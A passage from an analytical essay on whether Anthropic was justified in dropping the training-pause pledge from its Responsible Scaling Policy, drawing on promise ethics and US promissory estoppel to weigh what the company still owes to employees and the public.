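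The dates also do not show that any of these companies was responding to Anthropic. Meta published its revision only six weeks after version 3.0, and could have started work on it much earlier. In April 2025, OpenAI had already allowed itself to adjust its safeguards to those of competitors, and Google DeepMind took a similar step that September. The weakening of pause pledges that reviewers described in the July 2026 Index therefore began before Anthropic dropped its own.

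In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Voicing support required little of them. A joint slowdown would require each company to trust the others to keep their promises even when racing ahead looked profitable, and Anthropic has made its own promises harder to trust.

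## Whether changed circumstances justify dropping a pledge

Anthropic's main defence of version 3.0 is that keeping the old pledge might have made everyone less safe. If so, the people who relied on the pledge may have no right to the pause, but Anthropic could still owe them something else, such as an explanation.

### The competition argument

In version 3.0, Anthropic argues roughly as follows:

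1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, not just one.
2. Anthropic's rivals have not accepted limits as strict as its own.
3. If Anthropic paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would become less able to do safety research.
4. So keeping the pledge could make the world less safe.
5. A developer may drop a safety pledge if keeping it would make the world less safe.
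6. So Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause.

Premise 1 is true, but it doesn't show how much any one developer matters. If five factories poison a river and one releases most of the poison, that factory can do a lot of good by stopping. The developer with the most capable model may be in a similar position. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it still promises to delay a dangerous model when it has a clear lead.

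Premise 2 is true of pauses but not of safety policies in general. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it counted it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. Neither company had firmly committed to stopping regardless of what its competitors did, and both had since given themselves room to loosen their safeguards to match rivals with weaker ones.

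Premise 3 is hard to test because no leading developer has tried a long pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expects that a company that paused alone would look deluded and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted action on the competition problem. Karnofsky replies that the evidence would probably be too unclear for that. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but its longer studies haven't shown that it is high. Karnofsky's point is fair, but a company would be more believable if it gave up income to raise an alarm than if it published a worrying report and carried on.

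Whether changed circumstances justify dropping the pledge depends largely on how long the pause would last. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic might have to stop for years to meet the old policy's highest security requirements, and a company that stopped for that long would probably lose its influence. A pause of a few weeks or months need not have that effect. Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that a company can push its rivals towards better practices from second place. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Anthropic could keep doing this if it temporarily lost its lead.

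Anthropic also argues that one company alone may be unable to build the safeguards that the most dangerous models need. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the strictest security standard "currently not possible". This is a good reason not to promise the safeguards, but a poor reason to drop the pause, because the old policy required a pause when the safeguards weren't ready.

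Even if the first three premises are true, the argument has a gap. Premise 4 is that keeping the pledge *could* make the world less safe, but premise 5 applies only if keeping it *would*. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The possibility that a promise will later do harm is a stronger reason to prepare for that harm than to cancel the promise in advance.

### The pressure to say that a model is not dangerous

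Anthropic's second reason for the change, which doesn't depend on rivals, is that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Karnofsky says staff were under enormous pressure to find that their models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he worried that the pressure was distorting their assessments.

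The pause did give Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outsiders make that decision. A football league can handle a similar problem this way. A club's doctor has an incentive not to diagnose concussion, because the player would have to leave the pitch, so the league can appoint an independent doctor and still require concussed players to come off.

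Anthropic replied in version 3.0 that no well-established organisations or procedures existed for outside review of its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund think it could have done more to help create them. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that, by October, Anthropic had begun giving independent evaluators access to its lab and had let outsiders evaluate its latest model before release. Outsiders would still have needed the authority to make the decision, but the practical difficulty seems to have been smaller than Anthropic suggested.

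Version 3.0 reduces the pressure on Anthropic to understate a model's capabilities but does not remove it. If the company decides that a model is "highly capable", it may still have to submit to an outside review, or delay the model if it is clearly ahead of its rivals.

### Whether competition was a new fact

Thomas Hobbes thought that fear of the other side's conduct could void a covenant only if the fear was caused by "something arising after the Covenant made". His reason, given in the same passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that whatever didn't stop a man from promising shouldn't stop him from keeping the promise. Hobbes was writing about people who had made promises to each other, but Anthropic's rivals had promised it nothing, so his rule applies to the pause only by analogy.

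AI companies were already competing before 2026. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic warned of a "race to the bottom" between them, and METR raised a similar worry in its introduction to such policies, published the same month. Anthropic also says it recognised at the time that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by then.

After 2023, governments acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, politicians became more interested in economic competition, and tests for dangerous abilities gave less definite answers than Anthropic had expected. But these were mostly disappointed hopes. Suppose a man promises in January to lend his sister £5,000 in June because he expects a bonus in May. If the bonus doesn't come, his circumstances have changed, but he took that risk when he promised the money without mentioning the bonus. Similarly,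 Anthropic did not make the pause depend on what governments did.

Karnofsky further weakens the argument that new facts justified the change. He says that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by February 2026, and that the change was mainly meant to correct flaws in the policy's design.

Hobbes's rule is too strict, because a foreseeable event can still be a good excuse. A woman who agrees to look after her neighbour's toddler on Saturday knows that her own son might fall ill. If he has a seizure that morning, she should take him to hospital despite her promise. If he had been having seizures all week, she should still take him, but her neighbour could reasonably ask why she had agreed to help without mentioning them. Since Anthropic knew about the competition in 2023, it may have been wrong to make the pledge so firmly, even if it was right to drop it.

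### What the competitor clauses allowed

Anthropic can also argue that its pledge was conditional all along, because each version of the policy made some allowance for competitors.

| Version | What Anthropic would normally do if safeguards lagged behind | What would change this | What Anthropic would then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Pause | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, in which AI would help the defence | Loosen its restrictions after consulting governments, and explain why in public as far as possible |
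| 2.2 (2025) | Pause if interim measures weren't enough | Another developer reaching a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posing a serious risk to the world | Perhaps lower its safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
| 3.0 (2026) | Decide case by case and publish its reasons | A clear lead over its rivals, or strong evidence that all rivals with highly capable models have contained the risk | Delay until it has contained the risk or matched those rivals |

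Williams and Freund conclude that the old commitments were all conditional in principle. They are right, but a conditional promise still binds someone who can't show that the exception applies. A man who promises to mow a lawn on Saturday unless it rains still has to mow it if Saturday is dry, even though it may rain next month. Anthropic did not say in February 2026 that a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe, or that a careless rival had reached a danger threshold.

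The 2023 exception was also much too narrow to cover ordinary competition from a commercial rival with somewhat weaker safeguards. *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, described it as "a narrow case" involving a bad actor.

For the wider exception in version 2.2, Anthropic assumed that if another developer had already made the world dangerous, it would add little to the danger by lowering its own safeguards. The company had rejected similar reasoning in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make its own acceptable. In version 3.0 it argued instead that pausing could itself increase the danger, a stronger claim that the 2023 text did not clearly rule out.

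As Williams and Freund point out, version 3.0 also reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and might relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Both promises are conditional, but people exposed to the risks would much prefer the old one. Unless Anthropic is clearly ahead, one careless rival at the frontier is enough to free it from its promise to delay. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

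Anthropic kept some of the duties attached to the earlier exception. If it relies heavily on risks from its rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### Promises that it would be wrong to keep

Suppose a pause really would make a catastrophe more likely. Philosophers disagree about whether promising to do something wrong creates a duty to do it. According to Heir (2025), Seana Shiffrin holds that a promise alone cannot create a duty to act immorally. On her view, someone who promises to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery has no duty to turn up. Owens thinks the driver does have a duty but shouldn't carry it out. According to Owens, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert also treats such promises as valid and leaves open whether people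 should keep them.

Owens imagines that the driver starts to lose his nerve, so the robbers decide he isn't worth the trouble and release him from his promise. Owens argues that the driver ought to be relieved, because he no longer has to let them down. Shiffrin can say that the driver did wrong at the start, by presenting himself as taking on a duty he couldn't have. But the release doesn't undo that wrong, so Owens infers that it spared the driver a further one, breaking a binding promise. This gives Owens's view some support but doesn't settle the matter, since the driver might simply be glad to avoid an awkward scene.

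The dispute matters less for Anthropic than it may seem to, because stopping a training run isn't immoral in itself. Shiffrin objects to promises of inherently immoral acts, and she accepts that two valid promises can conflict. *Promising to Do Wrong*, a paper in an undergraduate research journal, separates promises to steal or kill from promises to do something merely worse than the alternative. In its example, Baker can give funds to History or Classics, and has more reason to choose History until she promises the funds to Classics. A promise to pause training, even at a bad time, is probably more like Baker's promise than a promise to steal or kill, though much more would depend on it. So even on Shiffrin's view, the pledge could have created a duty, and Anthropic needs another explanation of why it was free to drop it.

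### A duty that lapsed and a duty that something outweighed

Suppose a couple complain that their wedding violinist didn't play. If she told them only that she hoped to come, she never had a duty to play, and at most she owes them an apology for not being clearer. If she promised to play but the couple then called off the wedding, her duty lapsed, and she owes them nothing for staying home. If she promised to play but went to the hospital because her father had a stroke that morning, she still had a duty to play, but a more important one outweighed it. She did the right thing, but she owes the couple a call and perhaps some help finding another musician.

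People who defend Anthropic sometimes move between three claims. If the pledge was only a plan, Anthropic never had a duty to pause. If competition made the pledge pointless, the duty lapsed. If pausing would have been too dangerous, the danger outweighed the duty, and the people Anthropic owed the pause to may still have a complaint.

Owens's example of the promised holiday offers a way to tell whether a duty has lapsed. A serious injury can end the woman's duty to go, but a better invitation can't. If she has a mild injury that wouldn't justify cancelling by itself, she might cancel because of the injury and the invitation together. Owens thinks her choice may then be sensible but still wrongs her friend, because she is acting partly on a reason that her promise ruled out.

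Because Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop, it can't now use its loss of income and market position as an excuse for going ahead. Danger to the public if it stopped may be a better excuse. But both reasons favour going ahead, so it is hard for outsiders, and perhaps for Anthropic's own staff, to tell how much each one influenced the decision.

A promise can also rule out public danger as a reason for breaking it. Owens describes someone who promises a life-saving drug to one group of patients, then finds that it would save more people in another group. He may be right to give it to the larger group, but he wrongs the patients he promised it to and should ask their forgiveness, because the promise was meant to protect them from that choice. Without a promise, he would have reason to feel terrible about the people he couldn't save, but no reason to think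 he had wronged them.

The pause pledge was probably meant to rule out ordinary competition as a reason to drop it. A company with no rivals has much less reason to keep training a dangerous model, so a pledge to stop is most useful when there are rivals. The emergency exception left room for something worse than ordinary competition, but Anthropic didn't claim that this had happened. So if Anthropic had a duty to pause, competition didn't end it. Competition might one day have outweighed the duty, but in February 2026 Anthropic was only predicting this.

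### Keeping the pledge, using the exception or dropping it

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused when its safeguards fell short, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception for careless rivals, but it would then have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly, explained why and added other safeguards. They prefer the third option because they think a company should be honest about what it can do rather than keep commitments it won't follow.

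They do, however, expect that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a pledge to pause would have brought far more scrutiny than publishing a worrying Risk Report. They worry less about this than other critics do, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also argue that Anthropic should, by its own logic, press harder for regulation. They suggest that it could have made further commitments that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

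The objection to using the exception also applies to dropping the pledge. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that its rivals' models are just as dangerous, so it still has an incentive to understate how much risk its own models add. But it must at least acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms.

Some critics ask why Anthropic dropped the pledge before it required a pause, since that might never have happened. Karnofsky answers that staff couldn't work towards two incompatible sets of safety goals at once. He also thinks that dropping the pledge at the last moment would have taught other developers that they could abandon a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. These are reasonable arguments for acting early, but they don't justify removing the whole pledge. Anthropic could, for example, have promised to pause for up to three months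 while it published its evidence and asked governments and rivals to respond. This would have avoided most of the danger of falling years behind, and people who had relied on the old pledge would have kept part of what they wanted.

### Whether the excuse lasts

A duty that is merely outweighed applies again once whatever outweighed it is gone. If the violinist learns at noon that her father only had a migraine, and she can still reach the wedding by three, she should play. A duty that has lapsed doesn't come back. If the couple call off the wedding and then decide a year later to marry, they have to ask her again.

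If competition was Anthropic's excuse, the company should restore its pledge once its main rivals accept similar limits. In version 3.0, Anthropic partly commits to this by promising to match its rivals if they all contain the risk. Anthropic repeated the competition argument almost word for word in version 3.4, in July 2026, including the admission that the situation had not yet arisen.

Rivals have since shown some willingness to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto writes that when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, OpenAI also agreed to let independent evaluators inside.

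This is only weak evidence that rivals would make sacrifices for safety, because a company can call for a slowdown and let evaluators in without slowing down itself. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". None of this amounts to the matching limits that Anthropic says it needs.

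On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident had triggered the delay, that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow, and that the company had paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

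Karnofsky's supporters can point to this delay as evidence that Anthropic will act cautiously without a binding pledge. But it also shows that the company could manage at least a short pause while its rivals carried on, which weakens its case for removing every firm promise to pause on its own. An engineer who joined because of the old pledge has gained something from the delay but can't count on another one.

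Amodei also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new models this way, except for safety work. Such a law would remove competition between American companies as an excuse for a shorter wait, but competition with China might remain one, since Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

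He has other reasons for opposing a general pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A general pause would go much further than the one Anthropic pledged in 2023, but if the same reasons explain why Anthropic won't restore its pledge, an agreement among American companies may not persuade it to. The benefits of AI are not a changed circumstance either, since Anthropic mentioned them in the opening sentence of its 2023 policy.

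## What is still owed after a pledge is dropped

The violinist who missed a wedding because her father had a stroke owed the couple a call, even though she was right to go to him. Philosophers call this a secondary duty, a duty that arises from not meeting an earlier one. If Anthropic owed anyone the pause and was still right to withdraw the pledge, secondary duties may be all it still owes that person.

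### The point of a promise

Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, offer a way to work out these duties. They observe that people who make a promise normally communicate a reason for doing what they promise, either in words or through the context. If Alice tells Brandon she will be at the pub at eight, both understand that she is coming so that they can have a drink together. Riedener and Schwind call this reason the point of the promise. It has to be a reason to act for the promisee's sake that exists independently of the promise. By promising, Alice gives the reason more weight and rules out some of her reasons for staying at home.

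A promiser's duty depends on the point of the promise rather than its exact words. Suppose Alice promises to visit Brandon at eight because he has had a bad week. If she arrives at eight and leaves a minute later, she hasn't done what she owed him, even though she did what she said. A substitute is good enough only if it clearly serves the point of the promise at least as well. A woman who promises to wear her red jacket so that a friend can spot her at a rally may wear an equally bright yellow coat, as long as she tells him. But Alice can't send Brandon a set of records instead of visiting, since he could reasonably prefer her company.

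The point of a promise also determines what someone owes after breaking it. Melody promises her partner Lynn that she won't have sex with anyone else, then ruins the relationship with a long affair. The point of her promise was to maintain a relationship of trust, which is now beyond saving. Melody owes Lynn an apology and perhaps some reparation, but she doesn't have to stay celibate after they separate. Nathan promises his children that he will give up tobacco, then smokes a handful of cigarettes at a party. The point of his promise was to protect his lungs, which is still a reason not to smoke, so he should apologise and also has to stay off cigarettes from then on.

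The legal philosopher John Gardner defended a more general version of this idea, which he called the continuity thesis. In a passage Riedener and Schwind quote, he describes a secondary duty as "a rational echo of the primary obligation" that serves the original reasons as far as is still possible. Suppose a boy breaks his neighbour's window. Her need for a warm house was one reason not to break it, and it is now a reason for him to get it mended. Gardner's thesis covers all the reasons behind a duty, whereas Riedener and Schwind emphasise the reason the promiser communicated. On their account, any private hope Anthropic had of attracting recruits would not count as the point of its pledge.

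### What the point leaves unexplained

This account has trouble explaining why Melody owes an apology. If the point no longer supports doing anything, it can't be the reason she owes one. She seems to owe it because she wronged Lynn. So the account better explains why Nathan must stop smoking than why either of them should apologize or make amends.

David Owens would object that the account leaves out the promisee's authority. He thinks that breaking a promise can wrong someone even if there was never any other reason to keep it. Suppose Yuri promises Zora to count the blades of grass in his garden, which would do nobody any good. On Owens's view, Yuri wrongs her if he doesn't do it. Riedener and Schwind reply that Yuri hasn't made a real promise, because he hasn't presented the counting as worth doing for her sake.

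Riedener and Schwind are probably right about the grass, but Owens's objection is stronger when the promisee has a serious reason to want control. If Anthropic found a way to make an engineer exactly as safe as a pause would have made her, and safety was the pledge's only purpose, Riedener and Schwind would say that the company had met its duty. She might reply that Anthropic had promised her a limit on what its leaders could decide without her, and that she no longer has one.

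### The point of the pause pledge

Anthropic aimed its 2023 commitments at catastrophic risks, so the pause was meant to protect people from catastrophe. Dropping the pledge did not make its models any safer, so people still need that protection, and Anthropic's position is closer to Nathan's than to Melody's. But part of the pledge does resemble Melody's. Some people valued it as proof that Anthropic would not change its mind under pressure, and acting cautiously later cannot make the 2023 pledge proof of that.

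Every AI developer has a reason to prevent catastrophes, whether or not it has promised to. On Riedener and Schwind's account, a promise makes that reason weigh more for Anthropic than for a rival that promised nothing. The promise also gives the people it was made to a complaint of their own if Anthropic neglects that reason. This applies most clearly to people who received a personal assurance, since it is doubtful that Anthropic promised the public anything.

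Anthropic might answer that pausing alone would no longer protect anybody, so the point of its pledge no longer supports pausing. Riedener and Schwind discuss a similar change of mind. Rose, a Christian, promises to help Sam baptise his daughter for the good of the child's soul, and then becomes an atheist. She still owes him her help if Sam, knowing the arguments that changed her mind, could reasonably go on believing that baptism would do the child good. By the same test, whether Anthropic still owes a pause depends on whether a promisee who had the company's evidence about its rivals and its models could reasonably disagree with its conclusion. She can't judge that without seeing the evidence, so Anthropic should show her as much of it as security allows.

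Even if a pause would do harm, Anthropic may still owe something under its pledge. In another of their cases, Uma promises to kill a man who is competing with her friend Theo for a job. She has no duty to commit murder, but because her promise had the legitimate aim of helping Theo find work, she may have to do something else for him, such as proofread his application. If pausing is ruled out, Anthropic should likewise look for the next-best way to protect the people it promised to protect.

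### Early notice

A developer owes people notice if it has reason to think they are relying on a pledge and could still change their plans. Scanlon's loss-prevention principle supports this, and so do Riedener and Schwind, who think Alice must tell Brandon if she knows a curfew will close the pub.

Anthropic announced version 3.0 before any pause was required. Mowshowitz thanks the company for that, which he thinks was much better than quietly rewriting the policy just before releasing a dangerous model. But the notice came too late for anyone who had already given up another job because of the pledge.

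Anthropic announced the new policy on the day it took effect. In version 2.2, it had promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". Publishing a few hours ahead would satisfy that wording but give nobody time to respond. Anthropic reworded the rule in version 3.0 so that it may publish a new version on the effective date. No pause was imminent, so it could have published a draft a month earlier with little risk to anyone's safety.

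Employees knew much sooner, since early discussion of a similar policy was open to them by January 2025. In an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, the governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, and whether it had told all its staff. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that there had been no single moment of decision. He said that there was no secret version of the policy explaining how firm a commitment was, and that staff had only its writers' intentions, something like case law, and drafts of clearer policies that took a very long time to finish. Drafts close to the final text had been more widely visible for at least three months.

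This reply makes it less likely that Anthropic planned to deceive anyone. But in May 2025, about four months after many employees could have known that the company might drop the pause, Anthropic issued version 2.2 without changing its opening commitment.

A company can't announce every idea its staff discuss, and announcing a change that might never happen could mislead people. But a head teacher who knows that the governors are circulating a plan to close the school should mention it before enrolling a new pupil. Similarly, by late 2025, when drafts were circulating widely, Anthropic probably owed it to job candidates who asked about the pause to tell them that a change was being considered.

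### A truthful explanation

A developer that drops a pledge owes an explanation to anyone who acted on it, even if the change was entirely justified. These people need the explanation to judge whether they have been wronged and to decide how far to trust the developer's next pledge. The developer must give its actual reasons, in enough detail for people to dispute them.

Anthropic did fairly well here, since it openly set out its argument about competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was less frank when he denied that the company was making any kind of U-turn. Staff also stressed different reasons for the change. According to Mowshowitz, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. Holden Karnofsky put more weight on flaws in the original design. Both can be true, but if the design was flawed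 from the start, someone who relied on the pledge has more reason to ask why Anthropic's staff recommended it to her so firmly.

Anthropic was weaker on detail. It describes version 3.0 in two sentences in its change log, calling it a comprehensive rewrite and referring readers to a summary. Its policy updates page has links to marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and the small revisions from 3.1 to 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up comparison for that version would have been messy, but a table showing what had become of each old commitment would have been easy to read.

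### Next-best performance

A developer owes next-best performance if it can still take some action that serves the point of its pledge without causing the harm it dropped the pledge to avoid. For example, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's old policy, the interim measures that Anthropic could use in place of a missing safeguard included keeping the model's weights on an isolated network. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights.

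The main substitutes in version 3.0 are the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In each report, Anthropic must assess the danger and review any departures from the safeguards it described last time. Williams and Freund think that the reports help to make up for the loss of the commitment to pause. No other frontier company explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way, they write, and the reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied it.

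A report is not equivalent to the pause under Riedener and Schwind's test, because anyone who wanted protection could reasonably prefer the pause. A landlord who promised sprinklers but installs smoke alarms makes the building safer, but the alarms help only people who can get out. Readers of a worrying Risk Report can't escape the danger it describes. They can press Anthropic or their government to act, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed.

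Chris Painter of METR likes the emphasis on public reporting but worries that without a fixed threshold, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Mowshowitz doubts that fear of missing a published goal will push a company as hard as the prospect of having to stop.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists two goals that the company met by April 2. It had started two ambitious security research projects and written an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These were sensible but modest first steps, since starting a project is much easier than securing a model against a government's hackers. Anthropic says it will strive not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it.

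In July, Anthropic also cut back one of the substitutes by letting fewer employees read the full Risk Reports. In version 3.0, it had noted that employees who saw the unredacted text could object if the public version left out too much. The change is defensible on security grounds, but fewer employees can now make that check. In the July revision, Anthropic also promised to disclose each redaction in the public version and, where possible, briefly justify it.

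A developer can also offer next-best performance by campaigning for the rules that would make a pause worthwhile. Anthropic once thought this a suitable fallback, because it promised to "invest significantly" in such a campaign if it ever used the exception for reckless rivals in version 2.2. At the time of the change, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's leaders had rarely described the situation with proper urgency. They have since done more. Dario Amodei's calls for a slower pace and a compulsory wait between powerful models, and the six-week delay to the company's next model, serve the purpose of the old pledge better than a report does.

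Williams and Freund also suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain level of capability, which wouldn't depend on rivals. This would take little effort, and Anthropic has given no strong reason against it.

### Compensation

A person has a claim to compensation if she reasonably relied on the pledge, was left worse off as a result, and couldn't avoid the loss after she heard the pledge had been dropped. The difficulty is defining "worse off".

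Take the researcher who left a permanent university post in 2024 to design tests that would trigger a pause. Suppose the university paid her $160,000 a year and Anthropic paid twice that. When version 3.0 appears two years later, she resigns. After six months without work, she finds a series of temporary posts that pay $110,000 a year. Moving house cost her $25,000. Ignoring pay rises, tax and company shares, this is how she fares over ten years:

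| Period or cost | If she had stayed at the university | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| Next six months | $80,000 | $0 |
| Last seven and a half years | $1,200,000 | $825,000 |
| Moving house | $0 | −$25,000 |
| Total | $1,600,000 | $1,440,000 |

She has lost $160,000 compared with where she would have been had she not relied on the pledge. That figure depends on the assumptions. After six years she would still be $40,000 ahead, and valuable shares could cancel the loss. If she could easily have found another job at her old salary, Anthropic shouldn't have to pay for her decision not to look for one. The figure also leaves out her job security and her freedom to choose her own research. But these are ordinary disputes, which people settle whenever someone loses a career through another person's fault.

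The other way to measure her loss is to ask where she would be if Anthropic had kept the pledge. She would presumably have stayed and earned $3,175,000 over the ten years, net of moving costs, which is $1,735,000 more than she did. But Anthropic withdrew its assurance that it would pause, not her salary, which she could have gone on earning. The calculation therefore has to put a price on that assurance.

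Suppose the old policy had a 30 percent chance of forcing a pause, and a pause would have lowered her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The pledge then lowered her risk by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth $30,000 to her if she values her life at $10 million. Anthropic could reply that pausing while its competitors continued would have raised her risk by one percentage point, in which case dropping the pledge left her $30,000 better off. Nobody has the evidence to say whether she gained or lost.

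The pause would have protected everyone else too. At $30,000 each, protection for eight billion people would be worth $240 trillion, roughly twice what the world produces in a year. No company could pay that, and if the catastrophe happened, there might be no survivors to compensate. Money can make up for a lost career, but the continuity thesis suggests that Anthropic could better make up for the lost protection by reducing the danger in some other way.

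A company could help the researcher without settling all this. It could pay for a year of independent research while she looked for a permanent post, or offer severance to anyone who joined because of the pause and left within a few months of the change. The offer should require some evidence, such as a letter from when she was deciding, because otherwise everyone who already planned to leave would have a reason to claim it.

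### Apology and repair of trust

Anthropic owes an apology if it wronged someone, which it may have done even if dropping the pause was right. It could apologise for letting people think the pledge was firmer than it was, without saying it should have kept the pledge. Several employees have come close to such an apology. Thomas said much of the 2023 text, and many staff statements from 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself among those who had acted poorly. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

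Those admissions came from individuals on internet forums. In version 3.4, Anthropic explains why it changed the policy but doesn't apologise to anyone who relied on it. A short statement would have little downside for the company, unless it feared encouraging legal claims. A statement that named the particular mistake, allowing staff to describe a revisable policy as binding, would also mean more to the researcher than a general expression of regret.

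An apology alone won't restore trust. Williams and Freund think restoring it depends on whether Anthropic follows through on the new policy. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong about the company if it ever pauses for an extended period despite serious harm to its own interests. The six-week delay is the closest it has come, though he could reasonably say six weeks is too short.

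Anthropic could also be more careful with the word "commitment". Soon after the change, Thomas described the company as "committed" to new forms of risk reporting. Oliver Habryka objected that the company had just shown how little the word meant. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" instead, which Mowshowitz also rejected. The phrase is accurate if readers know that the policy can change overnight, but many didn't know that in 2023. Anthropic could make it more informative by promising, for example, 90 days' public notice before weakening any safeguard or reporting duty, except in emergencies. Unlike a pause, this promise wouldn't put the company behind its rivals, and people deciding whether to rely on the policy would know how long it was certain to last.

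## How the law treats withdrawn commitments

Judges and legislators have long had to decide what people owe when they give an assurance, let others act on it and then withdraw it. Their rules don't settle the moral question, but they resemble the ethical accounts in different ways, and the cases show what each account means in practice.

### Promissory estoppel in the United States

In 1840 a man in Alabama wrote to his brother's widow, offering her a place to raise her family if she came to him. She gave up her home and moved more than sixty miles with her children, but after two years he made her leave. She won $200 at trial but lost it on appeal in *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, which Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reprints. A contract requires consideration, meaning something given in exchange for a promise. Most of the appeal judges thought the man had merely offered a gift. The judge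 who wrote the opinion disagreed, because he thought the loss and inconvenience of moving should have been enough.

American courts now have a doctrine for such cases, called promissory estoppel. The best-known version is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that many courts follow. A promise is binding under section 90 if:

1. the promiser should reasonably have expected it to make the promisee, or someone else, act or hold back from acting;
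2. it did have that effect; and
3. enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires".

Section 90 is close to the reliance account of promising, except that it still requires a promise. That requirement would be the main difficulty for the researcher who left her university in 2024 to design tests for Anthropic's pause. Anthropic had good reason to expect its pledge to influence people like her, but it could argue that the RSP was only a policy, which it had kept the power to revise.

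A personal assurance from a recruiter would help her, and the company's conduct might too. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), a couple in Maine had often talked of leaving land to their children. Their daughter built a house on it for about $200,000 after her father agreed to the site, and he did much of the construction himself. Her parents then refused to give her the land. The trial court found their promises too vague to enforce, but Maine's highest court sent the case back because the trial court had considered only their general statements, not their conduct. A court might similarly read Anthropic's policy in light of what its staff told recruits.

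Even if the researcher won, she would probably get money for her losses rather than a pause. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a radio distributor wrongly tells a man that the manufacturer has approved him as a dealer and that he can start hiring. He spends $1,150 preparing but never gets the dealership. The distributor owes him the $1,150, but not the profit he would have made selling radios. The manufacturer could have cancelled the dealership at will, so the power to withdraw a commitment later doesn't always defeat a claim for money spent relying on it. The researcher's case differs, though, because the pause pledge was in force when she read it, while the distributor got a fact wrong.

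Another example fits Riedener and Schwind's idea that a promiser's duty depends on the point of the promise. A man buys a house on a hill after his neighbour promises not to build where it would block the view. A court will hold the neighbour to that promise only until the house's owners permanently stop using the view.

Section 90 doesn't require proof of reliance when a pledge is made to a charity. This is closer to the view that a promise binds whether or not it changed what anyone did. Abely (2022) writes in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* that only New Jersey and Iowa seem to have adopted the rule without qualification. Courts elsewhere have often enforced such pledges anyway, sometimes on very slight evidence of reliance, because they think private giving benefits the public. Safety pledges might deserve similar treatment for the same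 reason. However, a pledge to a charity has a specific recipient that can sue, while the pause pledge named nobody.

### Notice in English law

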